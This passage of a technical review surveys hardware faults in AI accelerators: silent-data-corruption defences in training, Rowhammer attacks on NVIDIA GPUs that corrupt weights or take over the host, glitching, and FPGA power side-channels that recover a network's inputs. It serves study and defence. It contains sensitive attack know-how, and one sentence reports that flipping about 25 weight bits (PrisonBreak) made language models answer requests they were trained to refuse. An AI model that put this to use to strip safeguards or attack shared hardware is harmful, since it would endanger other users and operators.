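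Computers round after almost every floating-point operation, so the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The software must therefore tolerate a small difference, which can hide real errors. For example, neighbouring BF16 numbers between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. If a row holds 1,000 outputs of that size, rounding them typically shifts the total by about 2.3, so an error of 1 in a single output can't be distinguished from rounding. A tolerance tight enough to catch that error would produce constant false alarms.

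Lei and colleagues avoided much of this by computing the checksum from the tensor cores' FP32 totals, before the final rounding to BF16. When they injected errors about as large as the normal FP32 discrepancy, the FP32 checksums caught 98 per cent of them and checksums of the rounded BF16 outputs caught none. The BF16 checksums caught every error only when the errors were 10,000 times as large.

In neutron beam tests on the Kepler GPU, algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) corrected about 60 per cent of YOLOv1's silent data corruptions (SDCs). Gnad and colleagues report that ABFT corrected every error it detected in the matrix multiplications, so the remaining SDCs presumably arose elsewhere, for example in the steps between multiplications. They also found that YOLOv1 was more resilient to critical SDCs with ABFT than with error-correcting codes (ECC) alone.

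Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) adds little arithmetic, but its overhead can be large. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion operations, and the checksums add about eight million, or 0.4 per cent. Yet Gnad and colleagues put the overhead at more than 60 per cent for some large networks. Simple checksum code has to read all three matrices from memory again, and on a chip with fast tensor cores, reading the data can take longer than the arithmetic.

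*Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes another practical difficulty, which is that optimised software fuses layers, applying steps such as ReLU before it writes the result to memory. The checksum has to be computed before ReLU, because the total of the outputs no longer matches once negative numbers have become zeros. This means changing the fused program to compute the checksums while the numbers are still on the chip, which also avoids most of the extra memory traffic. Lei and colleagues did this and measured an average slowdown of at most 2.35 per cent with all their checks running, although their system detects errors without correcting them.

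### Clipping extreme values

Value clipping limits how large a faulty value can be. Engineers record the largest value a layer produces in normal use, set a limit above it, and replace any value that exceeds the limit. Gnad and colleagues set the limit at 10 times the normal maximum in YOLOv1 and at 1.3 times in vision transformers. If a transformer layer's normal maximum is 6 and a flipped exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, clipping reduces it to 7.8. The result is still wrong, but it is no longer large enough to overwhelm the layer's other values. Clipping does not correct errors that stay within the limit, such as a 5 that becomes 0.

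With clipping, 14.1 per cent of YOLOv1's SDCs were critical, compared with 61.1 per cent when the GPU had only ECC. Clipping also reduced the share for SwinV2, a vision transformer, to 4.8 per cent. These figures are shares of all SDCs, not error rates, but they can be compared fairly if the total number of SDCs stays about the same. That is likely because clipping makes most critical errors tolerable instead of removing them.

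With clipping, the vision transformer EVA2 had no critical SDCs. This is the most striking result but also the least certain, because the true share of SDCs that were critical could have been as high as 31 per cent, compared with 37.2 per cent without clipping. A bound that high after zero critical errors implies that the test recorded only about ten SDCs. If clipping had no effect, all ten would be harmless by chance in about one in 100 such tests. Clipping therefore probably helped, but the data can't show whether it prevented nearly all critical SDCs or only modestly reduced their share.

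Better evidence would require a lot of beam time. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (2024) reports more than 70 hours of neutron-beam testing for 12 models on two GPU designs, an average of about six hours per model.

A limit on a layer's output can also be used to detect faults. In *Trustworthy Hardware-AI at the Cloud*, Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) set the limit for a network's first layer at the largest value seen in fault-free runs, which was 9.03 for ResNet-20 and 8.16 for MobileNetV2. If an output exceeds the limit, the accelerator repeats the calculation. If the repeated output also exceeds it, the fault is probably permanent and the system stops. This is an advantage over clipping, which keeps a damaged chip in service without reporting the fault.

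Simple measures of this kind stopped about 96 per cent of critical errors, with false alarms in fewer than 0.43 per cent of cases. But the test conditions were favourable, because the researchers simulated only single flipped bits in the first layer's 32-bit weights. In ResNet-20, about 2.5 per cent of these flips were critical. This is close to one bit in 32, as one would expect if the top exponent bit caused nearly all the critical errors, and such errors are the easiest to detect. The subtler errors of real damaged GPUs would be harder to detect.

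### Repeating the calculation

The most general check is to run every computation twice and compare the results. It needs no assumption about which values are plausible, and it covers ordinary arithmetic as well as matrix multiplication. If the results differ, the software repeats the work. With three copies, it can take the majority result and continue. The drawback is that two copies require about 100 per cent more computation, and three require about 200 per cent more.

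Running every operation twice to detect faults takes less extra computation in training, where much of the work is already repeated. To save memory, training software commonly discards the results of the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two results and repeats the remaining operations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 H200 GPUs, this slowed training by 3 to 14 per cent compared with unprotected training, and throughput was 12 to 35 per cent higher than with straightforward duplication. Together, these ranges imply that straightforward duplication slowed training by somewhere between 15 and 54 per cent, well short of 100, presumably because communication and waiting time don't double.

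Repeating a computation on the same machine almost always catches an error caused by a particle strike, but a stuck-at fault can produce the same wrong number both times. Running the copy on another machine solves this problem. Angione and colleagues suggest repeating a random sample of training steps on a pool of "shadow" servers. If these servers repeat one step in 100 and a defective GPU corrupts one step in 20, catching the GPU would take 2,000 steps on average. That is fast, since a silent fault can otherwise go unnoticed for weeks. The method needs extra servers and more data movement.

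Repeating work on the same GPU has been more useful for catching errors than the stuck-at model suggests. Lei and colleagues traced every silent error they found to a lasting defect in a particular GPU, but none of the defects produced an error on every run. In one test, they trained a small model 50 times on a defective GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. Two runs on such a GPU will therefore usually disagree when one of them is wrong.

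### Testing chips after they leave the factory

Factory tests easily miss defects this rare. Angione and colleagues point out that even a test covering 99 per cent of possible faults would miss about ten million in a chip with a billion logic gates. They also tested a simulated floating-point unit with both standard factory patterns and ordinary calculations. The tests were much more likely to miss delay faults (2,658 of 67,969), which only slow a signal, than stuck-at faults (430 of 71,692).

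Operators therefore keep testing chips in the data centre. Meta's Fleetscanner program runs long tests on servers that are out of service, and its Ripple program runs short tests alongside normal work. Testing has to continue for the life of the chip. Of the defects that Zheng and colleagues traced at ByteDance, 25 per cent appeared in testing before deployment, another 25 per cent within two months, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. The manufacturer attributed the defects to electrical resistance that changed gradually under heavy use.

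Standard tests find only a minority of these GPUs. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on defective GPUs from production.

| Method | What it does | Defective GPUs found |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | Run a fixed set of tests | 30.0% |
| GPU-Burn | Runs heavy matrix multiplications | 20.0% |
| PEPPA-X | Searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Loss and gradient monitoring | Looks for unusual values during training | 25.0% |
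| SDCHunter | Replays the training steps that looked suspicious | 100% |

SDCHunter, ByteDance's own system, achieved its perfect score on GPUs confirmed as defective, and it is one of the main ways the company confirms them. A defective GPU that SDCHunter never flagged would probably not be in the comparison. When the researchers injected artificial faults instead, it found 91 per cent of them.

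Lei and colleagues report that the manufacturer's tests caught only two of eight defective machines, whereas an earlier study put the share at about 70 per cent. They attribute the difference to selection, since all eight machines had already passed strict tests before entering service. Both results can be right, because a test may catch most defects in a new batch of GPUs but few of the defects that earlier tests missed.

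Tests can miss a defect that affects only some kinds of calculation. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four computed correctly on their tensor cores in BF16 and FP16, the formats most used for training, so they would have passed a stress test in BF16. Two failed in FP32, FP64, TF32 and 8-bit integers, one only in FP32, and one only in FP64.

Rare errors also take a long time to catch. If a defect spoils one matrix multiplication in a million, a test needs about three million repetitions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error. At a millisecond each, that is 50 minutes for one set of inputs in one number format. Lei and colleagues report that diagnostic software takes more than eight hours to identify one faulty GPU. Running an eight-hour test once a month would take up 1.1 per cent of a GPU's time, which is more than their continuous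 checks take. A faulty GPU can also pass the tests. One of their GPUs failed a memory test, passed every test after a restart, and produced silent errors again a month later.

After a suspicious event, SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves and has both repeat the same training steps from a checkpoint with identical data, so there is no need to guess which inputs will expose the defect. Healthy halves produce identical results down to the last bit, so the system compares short codes computed from the data at the boundaries between groups of layers. This comparison slows the replay by less than 4 per cent. A mismatch narrows the search to a group of GPUs. Training resumes without that group, usually within an hour, while engineers compare its calculations layer by layer to find the defective GPU.

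This works only if software fixes the order of every calculation and message, which slowed ByteDance's training by less than 0.01 per cent. Measuring too much can make faults harder to find. When Zheng and colleagues recorded detailed data on two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, apparently because the recording changed the timing of the work.

### Continuous checks during training

SDCHunter starts only after someone notices a problem. Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, also used at ByteDance, to check training continuously. A quick check runs beside each protected calculation and stores a small amount of evidence if something looks wrong. During idle moments, a slower check repeats the suspicious part to avoid reporting rounding differences as faults.

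AEGIS uses the FP32 checksums for matrix multiplication and compares results that the training software computes twice anyway. It also uses a property of attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, attention assigns weights that add up to 1, so certain gradients keep the same total as they pass backwards through the step. Suppose two tokens have the weights (0.75, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.6), and their incoming gradients are 2 and 5. The outgoing gradients are 0.75 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.5 and 0.25 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.5. The incoming and outgoing gradients both add up to 7. If a fault changes the weights so that they no longer add up to 1, the totals will usually differ.

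In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. It slowed training by only 0.86 per cent because it ran its checksums on a sample of calculations. It found 12 of the incidents by comparing repeated results and the other six through checksums and related warnings. Only three incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN, which supports the suspicion that operators' failure records greatly undercount silent errors. Without AEGIS, ByteDance might have recorded one incident per 12 million GPU-hours instead of one per two million.

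The engineers know of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, because its error occurred outside the main part of the model, where AEGIS had no checks. They looked for others by repeating whole training jobs and investigating crashes, and found none, though very rare errors could have escaped those searches too. AEGIS also issued 21 less certain warnings. Eleven came from GPUs that proved faulty, and three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are normal.

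In TrainSDC, published in August 2026, Xia and colleagues first measured which faults do lasting harm, then designed a separate protection for each kind. Errors in queries and keys, the numbers from which attention computes its weights, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest difference at the end of training. Since such errors are hard to detect later, TrainSDC computes queries and keys twice and compares 128-bit codes for the two results.

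Most other errors in the forward pass change the overall magnitude of a layer's output. TrainSDC checks for this change in four layers by comparing each GPU's value with the median of the others. If one GPU differs too much, the software discards the step's gradients and repeats the step before updating the weights.

TrainSDC makes errors in the backward pass less harmful rather than detecting them. It multiplies the loss by 2^15, which makes every gradient 32,768 times larger, and divides the gradients by the same factor before the weight update. In the earlier example, a gradient of about one millionth (2^−20) became 0.06 when the fourth bit from the left flipped in its BF16 exponent field, 01101011. After scaling, the gradient is 2^−5 and the field is 01111010. The same flip now turns a 1 into a 0 and divides the gradient by 65,536, so it almost vanishes instead of dominating the update.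 A flip in the top exponent bit remains dangerous because that bit is still 0, and changing it to 1 makes the gradient far larger.

Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on two small language models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, using six A100s. They injected 813 faults over about as many training steps, and each fault flipped four random bits in each number it corrupted. With 10 corrupted numbers per fault, the final loss of the unprotected models rose by 0.017 and 0.023, roughly a 2 per cent rise in perplexity. With 100,000, unprotected training broke down. TrainSDC kept the final loss within 0.001 of normal in every case. It slowed training by 1.65 per cent for Llama and 6.76 per cent for Qwen.

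For comparison, Xia and colleagues ran the method of Altenbernd and colleagues, which repeats a training step when the weight update looks harmful. In these tests, the method slowed training by 11 to 12 per cent and reduced the damage without removing it.

TrainSDC's alarms missed many forward faults, especially small ones.

| Corrupted numbers per fault | Detected in Llama | Detected in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
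| 10 | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |

The system caught every error in the queries and keys. The largest group of missed faults was in the attention weights, where the system missed 45 at each level, so corrupting more numbers didn't make these faults easier to find. Most missed faults evidently did little harm in these runs, since the models still trained normally. Gradient scaling alone removed most of the damage from the 10-number faults, but it couldn't prevent a breakdown when 100,000 numbers were corrupted. False alarms were rare, at one in 1,628 fault-free steps.

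The main weakness is the assumption that faults are transient. When an alarm went off, the researchers repeated the step with fault injection switched off, so the second attempt always succeeded. All the silent errors that AEGIS found came from lasting defects, which could corrupt the second attempt too. Comparing GPUs should still reveal some of these defects, and gradient scaling doesn't depend on how long a fault lasts, but neither method has been tested on a real defective GPU. AEGIS has stronger evidence for use in a large cluster, while TrainSDC is more informative about which calculations are worth protecting.

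None of these checks repairs a damaged circuit, so operators still need checkpoints to return to and spare GPUs to replace faulty ones. The next table compares how the defences handle each type of fault. Here, a "permanent" fault is one that gives the same wrong result every time.

| Defence | Transient fault | Intermittent fault | Permanent fault | Reported or typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
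| SECDED ECC | Corrects one flipped bit per word, detects two | Same, in memory only | Same, but a stuck cell uses up the correction | 8 extra bits per 64 |
| Selective ECC | Protects the most critical weights | Same, in memory only | Same, in memory only | Less extra memory than full ECC |
| ABFT | Detects errors in matrix products and corrects simple patterns | Same | Same, but recomputing may need another unit | Under 3% to over 60% more time |
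| Value clipping | Limits very large errors | Same, but doesn't reveal the chip | Same, but doesn't reveal the chip | A comparison for each value |
| Two runs on the same hardware | Detects nearly all | Usually detects | May repeat the error | 3–14% in training, up to 100% elsewhere |
| Two runs on different hardware | Detects nearly all | Detects errors in the repeated work | Detects errors in the repeated work | Up to 100%, less with sampling |
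| Three runs with a majority vote | Corrects | Usually corrects | Corrects if the hardware differs | About 200% |
| Standard in-field tests | No use | Found 20–37.5% of ByteDance's defective GPUs | Good if the test activates the fault | Up to hours per GPU |
| SDCHunter | No use unless the error recurs | Finds the GPU if the replay triggers the error | Finds the GPU | Under 4% during replay |
| AEGIS | Detects in protected calculations | Detected 18 incidents in production | Checksums detect, but repeated results may agree | 0.86% |
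| TrainSDC | Detects many and weakens others | Untested | Untested, and repeated results may agree | 1.65–6.76% |

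## Bit flips caused on purpose: Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses memory very often to flip bits in nearby memory that it isn't allowed to write to. The defences against accidental faults rely on bit flips being rare and random, and these attacks break both assumptions. Since 2025, researchers have shown that Rowhammer works on several NVIDIA workstation GPUs and that error-correcting memory doesn't always stop it.

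### How repeated accesses flip a bit

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory must regularly refresh every row of cells by reading it and writing it back. To read anything in a row, the chip first activates the whole row. Each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong bit. The next refresh then writes the wrong bit back at full strength.

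Memory has become easier to disturb as its cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites a threshold of 139,000 row activations to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues measured a threshold of about 11,000 for GDDR6, the graphics memory in many workstation GPUs.

Ordinary refreshing can't prevent the attack. On the GPU that Lin and colleagues tested, each row is refreshed about every 22 milliseconds. One activation takes about 45 nanoseconds, so nearly 490,000 activations fit between refreshes, 44 times the threshold. Refreshing 44 times as often would leave the memory no time for useful work.

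Memory chips therefore contain a more selective defence called target row refresh. If it detects unusually many activations of a row, it refreshes the neighbouring rows early. It tracks only a few rows and samples their activity only at certain moments, so an attacker can evade it by hiding the activations that cause bit flips among many others. Manufacturers keep the details secret, but researchers have repeatedly worked them out by experiment.

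### Why a chosen bit does more harm

A particle strike flips a random bit, which usually does little harm. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan used the gradients of the image classifier ResNet-18 to find harmful bits to flip. Flipping 13 of its 93 million weight bits cut its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. The weights were 8-bit integers, so no single flip could produce an enormous number, and the damage came from the combined effect of the flips.

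Those flips took place in software. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to cause similar chains of flips in an ordinary computer's memory. Later attackers had subtler aims than ruining accuracy. Coalson and colleagues needed at most 25 flips in *PrisonBreak* to make language models answer requests they had been trained to refuse.

How much an attacker gains by choosing which bit to flip depends on the number format. In FP16, a random flip in a weight of 0.5 has a 1-in-16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit and turning the weight into 32,768. With integer weights, a random flip would hit one of the 13 chosen bits about once in seven million tries, although other combinations of bits would also have worked.

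Rowhammer flips only weak memory cells, so an attacker has to get the victim's data placed on a cell that flips in the right direction. The number of flips per gigabyte is therefore a good measure of how practical an attack is.

### GPUHammer

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. GPUs are harder to attack than ordinary processors because their memory takes about four times as long to respond and NVIDIA doesn't disclose which addresses correspond to which rows. The team found only eight bit flips in four banks, which are sections of a memory chip.

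The researchers flipped the top exponent bit of one FP16 weight in each of five image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50. This single flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent. If flips occur at random positions, the chance that at least one of eight hits a top exponent bit is 1 − (15/16)^8, or 40 per cent.

The flip also has to change a 0 into a 1 to make a typical weight enormous. On the A6000 that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, 347 of 379 flips did this. This may not hold for every card, because the test pattern that caused the most flips in a later study filled the victim rows with ones, which can only turn into zeros.

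The attack assumed that the attacker and victim shared a GPU with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to enable ECC in response, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. This was sound advice at the time, because ECC corrects a single flipped bit in a word and the eight flips were all in different rows.

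### From wrong answers to control of the computer

Three research teams went further in 2026 by attacking the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A flipped bit in a page table can therefore give a program access to someone else's memory.

Hu and colleagues also found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of eight cards from the next generation, Ada. The 16 cards averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte but ranged from 233 to 4,051, so one card's rate is a poor predictor of another's. Once a suitable flip had been located, an ordinary user's program took 63 seconds on average to gain access to all the memory of both the GPU and the host computer.

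In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card. They caused 1,171 flips on it and 202 on an RTX 6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. A single flip was enough to let an attacker read and change any data in the GPU's memory.

GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host's memory only with the IOMMU switched off. This hardware unit restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can access. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that gained full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU use some memory belonging to NVIDIA's driver, and the attackers corrupted data there to exploit bugs in the driver (The Hacker News, 2026). They also stole cryptographic keys from an NVIDIA software library and reduced the accuracy of models.

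An attacker who controls the host can change a model's weights directly, without flipping bits. These attacks are therefore a greater threat to anyone running AI models than GPUHammer, which damaged classifiers. However, ECC stopped all of these attacks.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked out when the memory's built-in defence acts and how the GPU merges repeated memory requests. This let them disturb the target rows about 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had. On an A6000, GPUThor caused 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer, 45 for GPUBreach, 18 for GeForge and 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC off, taking over the host from an A6000 took about one minute, compared with about 22 hours using GPUHammer's method.

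The number of flips matters for ECC because an uncorrectable error needs at least two flips in the same word, which is 16 bytes long on these GPUs. Suppose n flips fall independently over N words. The expected numbers of words with exactly two and exactly three flips are approximately

double flips ≈ n² / (2N)

triple flips ≈ n³ / (6N²)

On the RTX A5000, the most vulnerable card, GPUThor caused an average of 23,597 flips per bank. Each bank has about 4.19 million 16-byte words, so the formulas give 66.4 double and 0.12 triple flips per bank, or about 266 and 0.5 for four banks. Lin and colleagues observed 306 double and two triple flips.

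| GPU | Flips per GB, ECC off | Double flips expected in four banks | Double flips observed | Triple flips observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 49 | 53 | 0 |

In total, the team observed 387 double flips and two triple flips. The simple model predicts the number of double flips well, though the observed count is slightly higher on every card, probably because weak cells are unevenly spread. The A5000's four banks, for example, had between 40 and 137 double flips each. The two triple flips are only weak evidence of clustering, since two or more would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

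The number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so ECC can seem secure until an attack improves. At GDDRHammer's rate of about 95 flips per bank, the formula predicts only 0.2 double flips across an entire A6000. GPUThor caused 151 times as many flips on that card, which implies about 23,000 times as many double flips.

### What happens with ECC switched on

The researchers tested ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let customers turn it on. Only the A6000 results therefore support the claim that the attack takes over the host with ECC on, though The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this for all four cards.

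In four banks, the team caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error. Attacking each bank took about a day, so an uncorrectable error occurred roughly once an hour. CyberInsider (2026) reports one reset every two hours, which doesn't match these numbers. By comparison, the records of the Delta supercomputer imply one double-bit error per 540,000 GPU-hours in normal use.

Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, as in a study of cloud servers, an A6000 under constant attack would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. Lin and colleagues estimate an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes for an A5000 with ECC, which would put it out of service almost half the time. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank, the GPU reports itself as defective. The A6000 did so within 18 hours. An operator could easily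 mistake the attack for worn-out memory, and a dishonest owner could use it to claim a free replacement.

The silent error was a triple bit flip. The ECC circuit decoded it as a single-bit error, and its correction flipped a fourth bit. Such an error could go unnoticed in a model's weights, and the researchers used one in a page table to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in suitable positions for an attack. They were exploitable because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. That was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off, but too short for the longer attack needed when it is on. With both protections on, the researchers took over the host only with the triple flip. If flips were independent, the 94 double errors would imply fewer than 0.1 expected triple flips in these banks. Either the team was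 lucky or weak cells cluster more than they would if flips were independent. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

Lin and colleagues infer that the GPU stores eight check bits for every 128 bits of data. Correcting any one flipped bit and detecting any two would take nine check bits, so either the GPU fails to detect some double flips or its error-correcting code works differently from what they inferred.

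### Which GPUs are at risk

All these attacks require the attacker to run their own code on the GPU. Someone who only sends questions to a chatbot can't control the GPU's memory accesses closely enough to flip bits. The attacker could be another customer on a shared cloud GPU or a user with limited rights on a university workstation. A company that trains models on its own cluster is less exposed, unless malicious code arrives in downloaded software.

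Having GDDR6 memory may not be enough to make a GPU vulnerable. GPUThor caused no flips on the A10, a data-centre card that uses GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the four vulnerable cards. It also failed on newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40, on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, and on the A30, which has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). However, the team tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of these cards and used methods developed for the vulnerable ones, so these cards may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

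The most powerful data-centre GPUs use HBM, and none of these studies flipped a bit in HBM on a working GPU. Lin and colleagues had already found no flips on an A100 with GPUHammer. The Next Web treats the A100's vulnerability as an open question because the card uses the same class of error correction as the workstation cards. This similarity would help an attacker only after a triple flip, and no one has yet shown even a single flip on an A100.

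Laboratory tests show that HBM cells are also vulnerable. *Understanding RowHammer Under Reduced Refresh Latency* (2025) cites two studies in which HBM2, an older generation, was as vulnerable as ordinary computer memory. *GPUHammer* cites a threshold of about 20,000 activations for HBM2, nearly twice the figure for GDDR6. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports tests of a related effect on four HBM2 chips, in which repeated activation caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as many bit flips as leaving the memory idle. But refresh was off for one to four seconds in these tests, at least 30 times the normal interval, so the results show a physical weakness, not a practical attack.

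Newer HBM3 chips have their own error correction in addition to the GPU's. This should make attacks harder, although researchers have defeated similar protection in DDR5 computer memory. The published GPUThor tests didn't include the H100 or B200, so the evidence for the GPUs that train the largest models is indirect.

### NVIDIA's response and stronger defences

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, summarises it for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, and no longer treats ECC as a complete defence. It also advises customers to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update can't fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

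The advice is reasonable, since with both protections on, the researchers could take over the host only through rare triple flips. But an attacker can still crash the GPU repeatedly, because double flips cause uncorrectable errors. ECC also takes up 6.25 per cent of a workstation GPU's memory and can slow programs by up to 10 per cent, which helps explain why many owners leave it off. Monitoring should reveal a long attack, because thousands of corrected errors are far from normal. But the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a short attack might finish before an administrator reacts.

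The simplest precaution is not to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. This raises the price of cloud computing and doesn't protect the host from a malicious program running on an unshared GPU.

A lasting solution needs new hardware. Memory could count the activations of every row, so an attacker couldn't hide any, and request extra time for refreshes when a count gets too high. Industry standards already describe such mechanisms. Stronger error correction could correct several flips in one word, but it would need more check bits, and a better attack might eventually overcome it too. Counting activations is more promising because it prevents the flips.

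### Glitching small accelerators

An attacker who can physically reach an accelerator has other ways to cause faults. Lowering a chip's supply voltage for a few nanoseconds slows its transistors and causes brief delay faults. A strong electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip can have a similar effect without electrical contact. These attacks, known as glitching, are most relevant to cameras, drones and other devices that run neural networks outside a guarded data centre. Physical access isn't always necessary, because on an FPGA shared by several customers, one customer's circuit can lower the voltage by drawing a lot of current.

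Glitching usually disrupts a calculation in progress, whereas Rowhammer changes stored data. The attacker therefore has to time the glitch to hit a vulnerable step, and the damage normally affects only the current input unless the glitch corrupts a weight as the chip loads it. Checksums and repeated calculations can detect the wrong result, but an attacker who can time one glitch precisely may be able to disrupt the repeated calculation in the same way.

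## Leaks through power consumption: recovering a network's inputs

On a shared FPGA, one customer's circuit can disturb another's by pulling down the supply voltage. It can also use the shared supply to learn about the other circuit's data. The victim's calculations lower the voltage very slightly, by an amount that depends on the data, and the attacker's circuit can measure the change. Measuring the voltage doesn't change the victim's results, so checks for wrong results can't detect the attack.

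### From pixel values to a slower signal

A circuit draws a small pulse of current whenever one of its wires changes between 0 and 1. Suppose an eight-bit register holds a black pixel, 00000000. No bits change if the next pixel is also black, but if it is white, 11111111, all eight bits change, along with many bits in the adders that use the pixel.

The current reaches the circuit through wires that supply the whole chip. These wires have resistance and inductance, so the voltage drops near a busy circuit. The lower voltage also slows the transistors in a neighbour's circuit.

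An attacker can measure this slowdown with a time-to-digital converter. At one clock tick, the sensor sends a signal into a long chain of delay stages, and at the next tick it records how many stages the signal has passed. A lower voltage gives a lower count. In *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs*, Moini, Tian and colleagues (2020) built a 256-stage chain from the fast logic that FPGAs use to carry digits in addition. Each stage takes 5 to 25 picoseconds, depending on the FPGA. A ring oscillator is a simpler sensor, but each measurement takes too long to track individual clock cycles.

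On their slowest board, a clock cycle lasts 20 nanoseconds and a stage takes 25 picoseconds, so a slowdown of one part in 800 changes the count by one. The team found with an external instrument that a voltage drop of about 2 millivolts, on a 1-volt supply, separated dark pixels from bright ones. If delay rises in proportion to the voltage drop, 2 millivolts changes the count by less than two. The attacker therefore has to average many measurements to distinguish a bright pixel from noise.

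### Recovering an image from a neighbouring circuit

Gnad and colleagues present the resulting attack as a case study on their image classifier, which has weights of +1 and −1 and here classifies handwritten digits. One of the 28 × 28 pixels enters the first layer's buffer in each clock cycle, so the attacker can match each of 784 sensor readings to a pixel. The attack uses only the first of the layer's 64 sets of weights, and the attacker doesn't need to know those weights.

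The attacker records the readings while the victim processes the same image 6,000 times. The attacker then averages the recordings, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 77 (the square root of 6,000). A filter removes slow drifts in the supply voltage by subtracting from each reading the average of the ten before it. If those ten average 120 and the current reading is 117, the filtered value has a magnitude of 3.

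Next, the attacker makes a histogram of the filtered values. Background pixels cluster at small values, while foreground pixels spread over larger ones. The attacker sets a threshold where the cluster of small values tails off and colours every pixel black or white accordingly. Standard image-cleaning software then removes stray pixels.

Moini and colleagues ran the attack on F1, Amazon's cloud service for renting FPGAs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation between the recovered digit and the original was 0.67 before cleaning and 0.72 after. It fell to 0.55 when the sensor and the victim were on different pieces of silicon in the same package. On the laboratory boards, the digit became recognisable after about 200 runs.

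F1 gave each FPGA to only one customer at a time, so the researchers put both circuits on an FPGA they had rented themselves. The experiment is good evidence that commercial cloud hardware leaks in this way, but F1 customers could not have used the leak to spy on one another. An attack is also possible without sharing, because a company might build its accelerator with an outside supplier's circuit block that contains a hidden sensor.

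The digits were easy to recover because their pure black background keeps the adders almost idle. When the researchers raised the background value from 0 to 1 on a scale of 255, the correlation on one board fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Pictures of clothing produced recognisable outlines but no fabric texture, which a two-shade threshold can't reproduce.

The need for thousands of runs is easier to meet if the victim analyses video from a fixed camera, because the copies of the input don't have to be identical. Randomly flipping the lowest bit of 20 to 80 per cent of the pixels in each copy left the correlation on the same board between 0.75 and 0.80. The attacker also has to know when the first layer starts, and Gnad and colleagues cite later work that detects this from voltage patterns.

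Other attackers replace the threshold with machine learning. Power2Picture trains a generative network on pairs of images and voltage traces to reconstruct images from traces. Gnad and colleagues report accuracy above 90 per cent in most cases, for several sets of greyscale images. *Mercury* (2023) describes a similar sensor attack that infers a network's architecture from a single run.

Language models can leak private text through the same physical effect. Some newer models condense a conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers called a recurrent state. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a circuit on an FPGA that reads such a state and measured its power use on the board. They used the measurements to infer which of four private conditions each of 64 invented people had mentioned, and were right for 51. With public data in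 place of the private state, they were right for 18, close to the 16 expected by chance. The circuit performed the same operations in the same order for everyone, so a fixed schedule alone does not prevent the leak.

### Retraining a network to keep its power constant

Gnad and colleagues propose a defence that changes only the victim network's weights. They aim to make the network produce almost the same voltage trace for every image while still classifying the images correctly.

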